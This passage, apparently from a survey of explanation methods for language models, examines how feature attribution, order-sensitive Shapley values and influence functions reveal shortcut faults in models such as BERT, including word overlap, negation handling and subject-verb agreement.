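### What a list of scores cannot show

Explanations have limits even if everyone is honest and the method works as designed. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both produce scores that add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for a baseline. Suppose two models each give "positive" a probability of 0.5 for a blank text and 0.9 for the one-word review "great". With the blank text as the baseline, any method with this property must give "great" a score of 0.4 for both models. But for the review "superb", one model might give "positive"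 a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The developer cannot use the identical scores for "great" to find out which model misreads "superb".

This limit applies only when the scores add up in the way described and the developer wants to know about inputs other than the text and the baseline. The second condition is usually met in searches for faults, since the developer wants to know how the model will behave on new texts. The developer can find out by running the model on those texts. In this example, a single run with "superb" would be enough.

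Luxburg's talk also presented a theoretical result about when Shapley values fully describe a model. Ordinary Shapley values give one score to each word. An extended version adds scores for pairs of words, then for groups of three, and so on up to groups of a chosen size n. These scores fully describe the model if n is at least the size of the largest group of words that interact in it. The ordinary scores, where n is 1, are therefore enough exactly when the linearity assumption holds and each word contributes separately.

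The number of scores needed soon becomes unmanageable. A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups in all. Many words may interact at once in a large neural network, so a complete list would be unreadable and a short one must average over the interactions. However, the result applies to complete descriptions, and finding a fault does not require one. If a model treats "Iran" as negative in nearly every review, an average can reveal it. A fault that appears only with certain combinations of words is more likely to disappear in the average.

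### Methods for current language models

Researchers have adapted feature attribution to models that write text, where each word of the output can have its own explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes highlights that score single words from those that score pairs of words or longer passages. In one example, a fact-checking task, the name "Rodney" occurs in both the claim and the evidence. Scores for single words can mark both occurrences, but they cannot show that the model connected them. Scores for pairs can show this connection, so they are better suited to detecting a shortcut like word overlap.

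Sun's thesis argues that no single form of explanation, and no single measure of an explanation's quality, is enough for all tasks, and it does not name a best method. Arras and colleagues' 2025 comparison covered a more recent model, LLaMA-3, but its ranking of methods is only as reliable as the assumption that the models used the verb's subject.

A developer therefore has to test a method on the model and the type of fault at hand. A developer with access to the model's internals can fine-tune a copy on data with a planted shortcut and see whether the method finds the shortcut. The copy differs slightly from the original model, but much less than a small decision tree would. Lyu and colleagues recommend using more than one kind of test, since most tests can only show that a method is unfaithful. If the model is available only through a company's servers, the developer cannot run most of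 these checks and has to rely mainly on altering the input and observing the answer.

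## Word order as a test case

The heat map of the doctors and the lawyers did not show whether BERT ignored word order, because it had no scores for order. Lu and Datta designed a method that scores word order and used it to look for faults in three language tasks. In each task they used the explanation to predict which new sentences the model would get wrong, so their study also tests the wider claim that explanations can find faults.

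### Shapley values

Lu and Datta start from Shapley values, which divide the payoff of a game among its players. Let N be a set of n players and v(S) the payoff that a group S of them can obtain. The share of player i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n – |S| – 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) – v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i. The second bracket is the amount that i adds by joining the group. The first is a weight. If the players arrive one at a time in random order, it is the probability that i arrives just after the members of S and before everyone else. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount that a player adds, over all possible orders of arrival. The shares add up to the payoff of the full group minus the payoff of an empty one.

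When the method explains a language model, the players are usually words and the payoff is some measure of the model's output. Lu and Datta used the probability of one answer minus the probability of the other. A mask or a random word replaces each absent word, and the remaining words stay in place. Word order never changes, so the method can't assign it any credit.

### Separate scores for words and positions

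Order-sensitive Shapley values treat a text of n words as a game with 2n players. Each word supplies two players, an occurrence feature (whether the word is present) and an order feature (whether it is in the right position). If an order feature is absent, the method moves the word and averages the model's outputs over the rearranged texts.

Lu and Datta move words in two ways. Suppose the text is "a b c d", and only a and b have their order features. The absolute-position intervention keeps a and b in place but lets c and d swap, which gives "a b c d" and "a b d c". The relative-order intervention also lets a and b move together, which adds "c a b d", "c d a b", "d a b c" and "d c a b". Moving a phrase this way preserves its effect if it means the same anywhere in the sentence, but not if the effect depends on a word being the first in the text.

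The smallest useful example is a model that outputs 1 for the two-word text "a b" and 0 for everything else, including any text with a masked word. The four players are the two words and their two positions. With both words present but neither position, the method tries "a b" and "b a" equally often, so the average output is 1/2. Under the absolute-position intervention, adding either position raises the output to 1, because fixing one word in place leaves only one position for the other.

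Four players can arrive in 24 orders. The position of a adds something only if it arrives after both words and before the position of b. That happens in two orders, and each time it raises the output from 1/2 to 1, so its score is 2/24 × 1/2 = 1/24. The word a adds something only if it arrives after b, which happens in 12 orders. It adds 1 in ten of them and 1/2 in the two where both words arrive before both positions, so its score is 11/24. The scores for the word b and its position are the same as those for a.

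| Model and method | Word a | Word b | Position of a | Position of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs "a b", absolute-position intervention | 11/24 | 11/24 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
| Needs "a b", relative-order intervention | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Needs both words in any order, either intervention | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Either model, ordinary Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | none | none |

Ordinary Shapley values are identical for the two models, but the new method distinguishes them. However, its order scores are very small for a model that depends completely on order. With only two words, fixing the position of one also fixes the other, so adding the second position changes nothing. Random shuffling also restores the right order half the time. The relative-order scores are larger because a single word has no relative order, so neither position contributes until both are present.

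The size of an order score is therefore a poor guide to how much of a decision depends on order. Lu and Datta expect order features to dominate in long texts if a model does not respond to any rearranged text. This is true when a few words are enough for the answer. But if the model needs every word, all 2n players are equally indispensable, so the words and the positions each receive half the credit. Comparing the scores of different models on the same sentences is safer.

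### A test with known answers

Lu and Datta first tried the method on artificial sequences of eight symbols, drawn from a vocabulary of 200. They trained networks to detect a repeated symbol at the start of the sequence, two identical symbols next to each other anywhere, or any repeated symbol. Every network was at least 98% accurate. They then explained the networks' answers for 1,000 sequences like 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7, which all three kinds of network should accept for different reasons.

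Ordinary Shapley values gave the same explanation for all three networks, crediting the two 1s equally. The new method also credited the positions of the 1s for the networks that needed them next to each other, but not for the network that accepted any repeat. The two interventions gave similar results for the network that accepted adjacent repeats anywhere, but different results for the network that checked only the start. For that network, the relative-order intervention spread the order scores over all eight positions, because moving almost any symbol pushes the pair out of place.

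The table below shows how well each method's scores correlated with the right explanation, where 1 is a perfect match. The transformer, the type of network that BERT uses, has separate numbers for a word and for its position, so Lu and Datta could apply gradient methods to both.

| Method | LSTM, words and positions | Transformer, words and positions | Transformer, words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, absolute position | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
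| New method, relative order | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary Shapley values | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Gradient saliency | – | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline for positions | – | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients, shuffled positions as baseline | – | 0.12 | 0.52 |

The comparison with ordinary Shapley values is less informative than it looks, because Lu and Datta set that method's missing order scores to zero, so it could not have come out ahead. The failure of the gradient methods matters more because they failed on the words as well as their order. Their results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.54 for saliency. Lu and Datta suggest that a gradient is a bad substitute for moving a word, and that integrated gradients, in going from one set of positions to another, passes through points that correspond to no real sequence.

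### Word overlap

For natural language inference, Lu and Datta compared three BERT models on HANS, the challenge set in which shared words wrongly suggest entailment. The first was BERT fine-tuned on MNLI in the usual way. The second, the augmented model, was also trained on pairs with an inverted hypothesis, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The third was a BERT model that researchers had retrained on "forgettable" examples, which a simple model that ignores word order could not learn. None had been trained on HANS.

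In this table, a positive score means a push towards entailment, which is the wrong answer for the templates scored. Each score is summed over all the words or all the positions, then averaged across templates.

| Model | Word scores | Order scores | Accuracy on HANS | Accuracy when the hypothesis repeats the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.01 | –0.60 | 58% | 100% |
| Augmented | 0.36 | –0.58 | 67% | 64% |
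| Forgettable examples | 0.37 | –0.69 | 72% | 94% |

The augmented model was right about every pair that swapped subject and object, like the doctors and the lawyers, but its order scores for these pairs were about the same as the original model's. The nouns' scores changed from strongly positive to negative. Lu and Datta concluded that the model had only stopped treating shared words as evidence for entailment and had not learned to use word order. In the model retrained on forgettable examples, the order scores for these pairs nearly doubled. The two retrained models looked the same under ordinary Shapley values.

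If Lu and Datta were right, the augmented model should also reject pairs in which shared words do indicate entailment. To test this, they replaced each HANS hypothesis with a copy of its premise. Every sentence entails itself, but the augmented model predicted entailment for only 64% of the copies.

This is clearly a fault, and the model's better score on HANS would have hidden it. It is less clear that the fault is a failure to learn word order. "The doctors visited the lawyers" and "The lawyers visited the doctors" contain the same words, so a model that ignored order would treat a copy and a swap alike. The augmented model rejected every swap and accepted nearly two-thirds of all copies. Unless all the copies it accepted were of other sentence types, it must have used order to some extent. Lu and Datta's claim that the *original* model uses only the words is also too strong, since that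 model's order scores sum to –0.60.

The retrained models' order scores differ only slightly (–0.58 and –0.69), and Lu and Datta examined only one model of each kind. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models differed widely on swapped pairs even though they had the same training data. Repeating the training might therefore have changed the order scores by more than the choice of retraining method did.

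An appendix to the paper reports order scores that complicate this account. On templates where entailment is the right answer, the scores sum to –0.37 for the original model, –0.09 for the augmented one and –0.22 for the one retrained on forgettable examples. Augmentation changed the scores most and in the right direction, and Lu and Datta acknowledge that the augmented model is the more order-sensitive of the two retrained models on these templates. They suggest that this could still be overfitting, because the model may have learned only that matching words in corresponding positions do not guarantee entailment. They may be right, but then a change in order scores counts as learning on one half of HANS and as overfitting on the other. A sum near zero is ambiguous in any case, because it could mean that the positions do not matter or that large positive and negative scores cancel out. The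 test with copied premises is more convincing than the order scores that led to it.

### Negation

Lu and Datta next examined four sentiment models (DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and StructBERT). The film reviews used to train the models contained too few simple negations, so the researchers generated 3,072 sentences such as "The movie is not good" and "The movie is very good". All four models classified at least 99% of these sentences correctly.

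The order scores showed a difference that accuracy did not. In "not bad", the positions of both words mattered for every model. In "not good", they mattered less, and hardly at all for DistilBERT and BERT. This is probably because these models treat "not" as a negative word in its own right. Adding "not" to "good" then gives a negative answer in either order, but in "not bad" the model has to use "not" to reverse the meaning of the word after it.

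In an earlier study, *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020), Lu, Wang, Datta and a colleague found a similar pattern with a different method. They used gradients to trace how each word's influence passed through BERT's layers. In "not good", the two words did not interact, and "not" contributed much more to the negative answer than "good" did. In "not bad", the two words interacted in an inner layer. These were two chosen examples, and the researchers acknowledged that their claims about how BERT handles such concepts needed more quantitative support.

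If BERT treats "not" the same way before and after "good", a "not" that follows the adjective should cause errors. To test this, Lu and Datta added phrases such as "not gonna lie" and "never as expected" to sentences without negation. As controls, they put a comma before the phrase or moved it to the start of the sentence.

| Test sentences | DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa | StructBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
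| "The movie is good not gonna lie" | 85% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| The same with a negative adjective | 96% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| "The movie is good, not gonna lie" | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Phrase at the start, positive adjective | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two models with the smallest order scores for "not good" made the most mistakes, as Lu and Datta had predicted. The control sentences also contain "not", so if BERT simply counted the word as negative wherever it appeared, a comma would not have brought its accuracy back to 99%. BERT must take account of how close "not" is to the adjective, even if it often ignores which comes first.

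BERT's 91% on negative sentences fits the order scores less well. The scores for "not bad" suggested that BERT needed "not" to come before "bad", but in some sentences a "not" after the adjective seems to have changed BERT's answer from negative to positive. Some of the test sentences are also hard to judge. "The movie is good not as expected" could express disappointment, and English speakers sometimes cancel a statement with a joking "not" at the end. "Not gonna lie" is a fairer test because it clearly leaves the sentiment unchanged.

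### Subject-verb agreement

For subject-verb agreement, Lu and Datta used models without fine-tuning. In each sentence, a noun that differed from the subject in number came between the subject and the verb. Some sentences had an object relative clause ("the surgeons that the chef owes ___ short") and others had a subject relative clause ("the surgeons that owe the chef ___ short"). Order scores were high, as expected for a grammatical task.

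To see whether the models relied on the subject being near the start of the sentence, Lu and Datta subtracted the relative-order score for the subject's position from its absolute-position score. They then put one of 23 punctuation marks and other symbols, such as "#", in front of each sentence, which moves the subject one place later without affecting the grammar.

| Model | Object clause, difference in scores | Object clause, accuracy before and after | Subject clause, difference in scores | Subject clause, accuracy before and after |
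|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.04 | 91%, 86% | 0.12 | 92%, 79% |
| BERT-Base | –0.03 | 93%, 93% | 0.11 | 99%, 94% |
| BERT-Large | –0.05 | 81%, 81% | 0.09 | 96%, 92% |
| RoBERTa | –0.04 | 71%, 71% | 0.09 | 72%, 64% |

Lu and Datta's text contradicts itself about which type of clause has the problem. In one sentence, they report the large difference in scores in subject clauses but conclude that the model relies on absolute position in object clauses. They also write that the models are more accurate on object clauses and attribute this to absolute position. Their figures point to subject clauses, where both the differences in scores and the drops in accuracy are larger, and they draw the same conclusion from their experiment. The models were also more accurate on subject clauses before the change. The results of the 2020 study of a small BERT are similar, with 100% accuracy on subject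 clauses and 96% on object clauses.

Object clauses serve as a control, because an extra symbol that merely confused the models should have harmed both clause types. Three of the four models lost no accuracy on object clauses, so the models do seem to rely on position. However, the drops in accuracy are modest, and the scores do not predict their size. BERT-Base has a larger difference in scores than RoBERTa but lost about half as much accuracy.

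The word "that" had a high order score but almost no score as a word. Lu and Datta took this to mean that it marks a boundary in the sentence and carries no information about number. The 2020 study had argued instead that BERT sometimes treats "that" as a singular pronoun. If so, the word would help BERT with singular subjects and hurt it with plural ones. These effects could cancel out in an average over both kinds of sentence, so the low word score does not rule out the 2020 interpretation.

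### Limits of the method

All three diagnoses depend on sentences from templates, partly because Lu and Datta's explanations for HANS and for agreement are averages over many sentences. Averaging in this way requires each position to have the same grammatical role in every sentence, which isn't the case in ordinary text. The method can also explain single sentences, as it did for negation, but then it is harder to tell whether a fault is general or specific to that sentence.

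The method also has to run the model on scrambled sentences, which are even less like normal language than sentences with missing words. Lu and Datta chose this deliberately, to learn how the model represents order and not how words are normally arranged. But an order score may partly measure how a model reacts to nonsense. Their new test sentences reduce this problem somewhat, especially the copied premises, which are ordinary English.

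Doubling the number of players makes the calculation slower. For sequences of eight symbols, the new method ran the model about 2,300 to 2,500 times per sequence, compared with about 330 for ordinary Shapley values. This was practical for BERT, taking about five minutes for each HANS template. A developer who had to pay a company for each run of a large model might find the method too expensive, and would also need the model's answer scores.

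In *OrdShap*, Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025) calculate how much a feature contributes at every position in a sequence while shuffling the other features. The average of these contributions is the importance of the feature itself, and the slope of a line fitted to them across positions is the importance of its position. They believe this is the first method to separate the two effects, although Lu and Datta had already done so in 2022.

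Hill and colleagues found that the position of an event in hospital records could matter a lot. For one patient, ordinary Shapley values made a routine glucose test look important to a model that predicted the length of stay. The new scores indicated that the test mattered mainly because of its timing, and that a later test pointed to a longer stay. In film reviews, moving whole sentences had little effect on DistilBERT's answers. A single slope is less suitable for the faults that Lu and Datta found, because the effect of "not" depends on whether it comes before "good", not on how early it comes in the review.

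### Shuffling experiments

Before Lu and Datta, researchers had noticed that scrambling a sentence often barely reduced a model's accuracy. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) offered one explanation. According to Lu and Datta, the paper found that the single most important word was enough to classify more than 60% of sentiment examples correctly. A scrambled review still contains that word, so a model can still use it.

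In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained models on text with scrambled word order. The models could still do well on the tasks they were later fine-tuned for. The researchers concluded that models like BERT probably succeed mostly because they learn which words occur together, not because they have discovered syntax.

These experiments reveal as much about the tasks as about the models. If "amazing" is enough to classify a review, even a model that understood word order perfectly would still classify the review correctly after its words were shuffled. Sinha and colleagues therefore called for harder tasks. Unlike shuffling alone, Lu and Datta's approach shows which positions influence a model. It also leads to sentences like "The movie is good not gonna lie", which a model gets wrong if it ignores word order.

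Models may also represent word order without using it for a given task. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) measured how much BERT's internal representations changed when blocks of words were shuffled. Similarity to the original fell from 0.89 for shuffled blocks of eight words to 0.72 for shuffled single words, so BERT's representations do depend on word order. For GPT-2 and RoBERTa, averaging the representations over the text hid more of the effect. A finding that a model is insensitive to word order can therefore depend on how researchers summarize its representations.

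Ignoring word order is more serious in some languages than in others. English relies on word order to distinguish subject from object, while languages with richer word endings can often do so without it. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) notes that multilingual studies of this topic are rare. It tests two older multilingual models in five languages by changing the order of words and also removing their endings, so the two sources of information can be compared.

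### Word order in current models

Lu and Datta's models date from 2018 and 2019, and the overlap fault in its original form has since become much rarer. GPT-4 already got every overlap pair right in Yuan and colleagues' test. But large models can still answer correctly with very little information about word order when the words themselves contain the answer.

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) scrambled the written reasoning that models use to answer problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Models still answered correctly 62–90% of the time with all the words in random order, but less than 3% of the time when random words replaced the original ones. OLMo-3.1-32B-Base, which has no instruction training, did about as well on scrambled reasoning as its instruction-trained version, so this tolerance probably comes from the initial training on text. The models only had to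 extract an answer from reasoning that was already written. Scrambling the words leaves each number intact, so finding the answer may not require following the argument.

Results differ on other tasks. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), models had to restore scrambled expressions to their original form. They often failed even on expressions they could explain well in the normal order. They recovered only 18% of these when no two neighbouring parts had stayed together, and 40% when two neighbouring pairs had.

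Models can also be sensitive to order where they should not be. *The Order Effect* (2025) reports that rearranging parts of the input almost always reduced accuracy, and that reordering the choices in a multiple-choice question consistently made even the strongest models tested less accurate. Reordering the choices does not change which one is correct. A model could therefore pass a test that penalizes ignoring order and still be unsound, because a sound model responds to order only where order affects the answer.

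### Negation in current models

The evidence on negation is less reassuring. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes recognizing a negating word from working out which part of the sentence it affects (its scope). BERT got the scope wrong in "good not gonna lie". The tests of larger models mostly measure whether the final answer is right, so they often don't show which of the two abilities is missing.

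*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reviews several such tests. Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models could be less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and that only instruction training reduced this trend. García-Ferrero and colleagues tested models on about 400,000 sentences and found that they relied on superficial cues. Fine-tuning reduced this reliance but did not eliminate it. Elkins and Chun studied ethical decisions in 2026 and found that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the instruction contained a simple negation and 100% of the time when it contained a compound one.

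In the benchmark's results, models' accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix, such as "un-", or as the word "not". Both versions meant the same thing, so a sound model should have done equally well on them. This comparison can show that a model mishandles negation without using an explanation method, but it can't show where the error arises.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such errors inside open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. They found that components within the models processed negation correctly even when the final answer was wrong, but attention in the later layers promoted simple shortcuts. Switching off the attention modules responsible greatly improved accuracy on questions with negation.

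They also found that Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B handle a phrase like "not gas" in two ways. The models partly suppress ideas related to gas, but mostly build a representation of the whole phrase that favours liquids and solids. Both models are small by current standards, so larger ones may work differently. Still, a drop in errors when a component is switched off is stronger evidence about the cause than a high attribution score. Much of the problem lies in later layers that override what the models have learned about negation. A developer who saw only the wrong answers might assume that the models had never learned negation and train them on more of it.

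## Other faults found with explanations

Lu and Datta needed a new method because ordinary word scores cannot show whether a model ignores word order, but these scores do reveal many simpler faults. The best-known example, also one of the earliest, comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME and tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about atheism or Christianity.

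### Header words in newsgroup posts

The classifier was right about 94.0% of the posts held back for testing. But when Ribeiro and colleagues explained one of its predictions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the posts' headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are from the atheism group. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a different classifier, trained on the same collection, that gave one post a 58% probability of being about atheism. LIME's score for "Posting" was 0.15, so deleting the word should lower the probability to about 43%.

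Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject to test the classifier on new inputs. They also trained a second version after removing many of the unsuitable words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained without many of the unsuitable words | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who compared only accuracy on newsgroup posts would have chosen the original classifier, which did little better than guessing on web pages. The second version still got nearly a third of the web pages wrong, probably because web pages also differ from newsgroup posts in other ways. Testing the original on web pages without LIME would have shown a developer that it did badly, but not which words to remove.

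People with no training in machine learning could choose which words to remove. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers ten posts at a time, with up to ten important words for each, and asked which words the classifier should not use. Three rounds took about 11 minutes and removed about 200 words on average. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers did not know about those pages.

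Readers can also miss a fault that an explanation shows. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes a classifier that separated posts about electronics from posts about cryptography. For one post, LIME repeatedly selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", which the paper treats as relevant words that make the model seem credible. But Netcom was an internet provider, and "sternlight" looks like the surname of someone who posted there. Ribeiro and colleagues had warned that classifiers can pick up the names of frequent posters even without the headers, so "sternlight" and "netcom" may have been signs of the same fault.

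### Questions that models hardly read

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) applied integrated gradients to question-answering models, with an empty question as the baseline. It found models that ignored words they should have used, whereas the newsgroup classifier had relied on irrelevant ones.

One model answered questions about pictures. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", it correctly answered "very". Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high scores. The word "symmetrical" did not, although nobody can understand the question without it. When Mudrakarta and colleagues changed it to "spherical", the model still answered "very". It gave the same answer to "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building".

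Across many questions, generic words such as "what", "how" and "many" got most of the high scores. Mudrakarta and colleagues predicted that they could mislead the model by putting such words in a phrase that adds nothing to the question, such as "in not many words". For comparison, they tried phrases whose words had low scores, such as "answer this for me".

They did the same with a model that answers questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations, such as "take the first row". The table below shows the results. For the added phrases, a question counts as correct only if the model answered it correctly with every phrase in the set.

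| Task | Change to the input | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | With comparison phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Phrases made from high-scoring words | 61.1% | 19% | 46.9% |
| Tables | Phrases made from high-scoring words | 33.5% | 3.3% | 27.1% |
| Tables | Deleting words such as "the" | 33.5% | 28.5% | – |
| Tables | Reordering the rows of the table | 33.5% | 23% | – |

The comparison phrases are needed because any added phrase might confuse a model. They are shorter on average than the others, but length does not seem to explain the difference. The picture model's accuracy was 32.5% with "in not many words" and 49.8% with "answer this for me", although both phrases have four words. The scores had therefore identified words that influenced the model.

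A later study, *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020), reports similar results for other models that answer questions about pictures. One of them, Pythia, answered 53% of ordinary questions correctly and 35% of empty ones. The most effective prefixes brought its accuracy close to 35%. One model answered "1" to the question "in not many words what is the color of this fruit?", as if the word "many" had made it a counting question.

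Reordering the rows tested for a different fault. When asked "which nation earned the most gold medals", the table model chose the operation that takes the first row, and the word "gold" had a high score for that choice. The answer was right only because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals, so the model's accuracy on that table could not have revealed the error. Other researchers had already made a set of tables with altered row order, so a developer could have found the problem without an explanation, but would have needed a reason to test for it.

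Tests of models' answers had already revealed some of these weaknesses. Agrawal and colleagues found in 2016 that models that answer questions about pictures often settle on an answer after a small part of the question. Jia and Liang showed in 2017 that adding a misleading sentence to a passage could change a reading model's answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues used word scores to predict when such a sentence would fool the model. Across 1,000 cases, the added sentence succeeded 37% of the time if it left out a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and 60% of the time otherwise.

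### Tracing faults to the training data

Word scores for a single input cannot show where a model learned a shortcut. They are also poorly suited to finding word overlap. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, looked for evidence of overlap in the training examples instead. The influence of a training example z on the model's answer to a test input is approximately

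influence(z) = ∇L(test) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to an answer. For the test input, the loss is calculated for the answer the model gave. Each ∇L lists how the loss changes with each of the model's learned weights, and H describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. A positive score means the model would probably be less confident in its answer if z had not been in the training data.

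The theory behind the formula assumes a simpler loss than BERT's, so Han and colleagues checked the formula by retraining BERT. When they removed the 10% of training examples with the highest scores, BERT's confidence in its answers on natural language inference fell by an average of 11.6 percentage points. Removing a random 10% made almost no difference.

They then explained answers to pairs from HANS, the challenge set for word overlap. BERT correctly answered that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". The most influential training examples included "Because you're having fun" paired with itself, and "Inverse price caps" paired with "Inward caps on price". These pairs share words, as the test pair does, but they don't show how active and passive verbs relate. This raises the suspicion that BERT relied on word overlap, which its accuracy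 could not have revealed because its answer was right.

This evidence is suggestive, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that finding a shortcut in the influential examples does not prove that the model used it. The association they measured between influence and word overlap was almost the same whether BERT predicted "entailment" (0.00328) or "non-entailment" (0.00330). They concluded that BERT still detects the overlap when it predicts "non-entailment". But their measure may mostly reflect how similar the training pairs are to the test pair. Every pair in HANS has complete overlap, so similar training pairs will tend to have a lot of it too, even if the model's prediction depends on something else. In any case, McCoy and colleagues had already found the overlap fault from models' predictions alone.

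*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes influential examples easier to read by highlighting the words that give them their influence. The researchers first tried this on known faults. Some IMDb reviews contain a rating such as "6/10". Inverting these numbers changed BERT's answer for 34% of the test reviews, which confirmed that BERT used the numbers. Integrated gradients ranked a number among the five most important words for 78% of these reviews, and the best combined method did so for 99%.

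Pezeshkpour and colleagues also reported faults that they believed were new. Sap and colleagues had previously found, from models' outputs, that hate-speech detectors give higher toxicity scores to posts in African-American Vernacular English. Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked for causes of this bias in a BERT model trained on tweets. They found nothing useful from influential examples alone, but the combined method picked out "@", "!", "you", "is", "white" and "trash". They expected such words and symbols to be irrelevant to toxicity. To check, they hid each one in tweets that contained it. The model changed its answer for 7.6% of tweets with "!", 10.5% with "@" and 33.3% with "white", compared with 1.8% when they hid a random word.

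These checks confirm that the model uses the words, but not that using them is always wrong. "White trash" is an insult, so a sound model might well change its answer if someone hides "white" in that phrase. The model's reliance on punctuation marks is more convincing evidence of a fault. Neither result shows how much these words contribute to the bias that Sap and colleagues found.

The strongest new finding concerns BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. For questions the model got wrong, the most influential training examples often had the same form as the test question. One test question was "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", and its most influential training example was "Is that basil the same as sweet basil?" This suggested that the model was responding to the form of the question instead of its meaning. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore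 rewrote all the test questions of this form. Changing "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but the model reversed only 23% of them. It also changed 10% of its answers when the new wording meant the same as the old. A test set with only one form of each question could not have revealed these errors.

Finally, nine graduate students tried to identify shortcuts that the researchers had planted in film reviews, for example by adding certain neutral adjectives to the positive training reviews. The students identified 47.0% of the shortcuts with the combined method, 31.6% with integrated gradients and 3.7% with influential examples alone. The study was small, and even with the best method the students missed more than half of the shortcuts, although they knew they were looking for words linked to a label and could test their guesses on the model.

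Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider the biggest limitation of their approach to be that it needs a good validation set. The method explains individual answers, so the developer has to start with inputs where the fault appears.

### Following agreement through a model

Other methods trace how information travels inside a model. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) examines how the subject's grammatical number reaches the verb in a sentence such as "The boys behind the tree run". The model studied is a two-layer network that reads a sentence word by word.

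The chain rule of calculus divides the subject's influence among all the routes through the network. The influence along one route is the product of the slopes at each step, and these products add up to the total influence. Lu and colleagues isolated grammatical number by comparing each noun with the midpoint between the network's representations of its singular and plural forms.

The same route carried the most influence in every type of sentence Lu and colleagues tested. In sentences with a phrase like "behind the tree", it accounted for 5–10% of the subject's positive influence, a large share for one of almost 7,000 routes. The network stored the subject's number mainly in two of the 650 units in its second layer and kept it there until the verb. Other researchers had found the same two units by switching units off. One would hope to see this in a sound model, and Lu and colleagues concluded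 that the network had learned agreement as a largely general rule.

However, the noun between the subject and the verb also influenced the verb through the same kind of route, even though in English grammar the verb's form should not depend on that noun. To test whether the noun's route caused errors, the researchers replaced the activity along it with average values.

| Subject and intervening noun | Original accuracy | Accuracy without the intervening noun's route |
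|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 95% | 95% |
| Singular, plural | 74% | 94% |
| Plural, singular | 80% | 92% |
| Plural, plural | 97% | 91% |
| Average | 87% | 93% |

Without the extra route, the network did much better on sentences whose nouns differ in number but worse on sentences whose nouns are both plural. The wrong noun had therefore been helping it get some of the sentences with two plural nouns right. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this, though it would have revealed the errors on sentences whose nouns differ in number, because tests of agreement often include such sentences.

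In their other 2020 study, on BERT, Lu and colleagues found a similar case of right answers for a wrong reason. They compared sentences in which the clause after a singular subject contained the verb "love", "hate" or "like". BERT seemed to treat "love" and "hate" partly as singular nouns, which pushed it towards the correct singular verb. It was right 100% of the time with "love", 99% with "hate" and 82% with "like", which had less of this effect. Plural subjects would test this explanation directly, since "love" should make BERT less accurate with them if the explanation is right.

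To check the method, they set most of BERT's internal values to zero and kept only those on the routes the method had selected. BERT still chose the right verb in 96% of sentences with an object relative clause, the same as before. When they chose the routes by attention weights instead, it did so in 61%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they kept the routes of words that pushed BERT towards the correct answer. On another task, matching a pronoun such as "herself" to a person's gender, the same procedure raised BERT's accuracy from 73% to 99%, so the reduced model can't be a fully accurate account of how the original works.

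### Features that people can name

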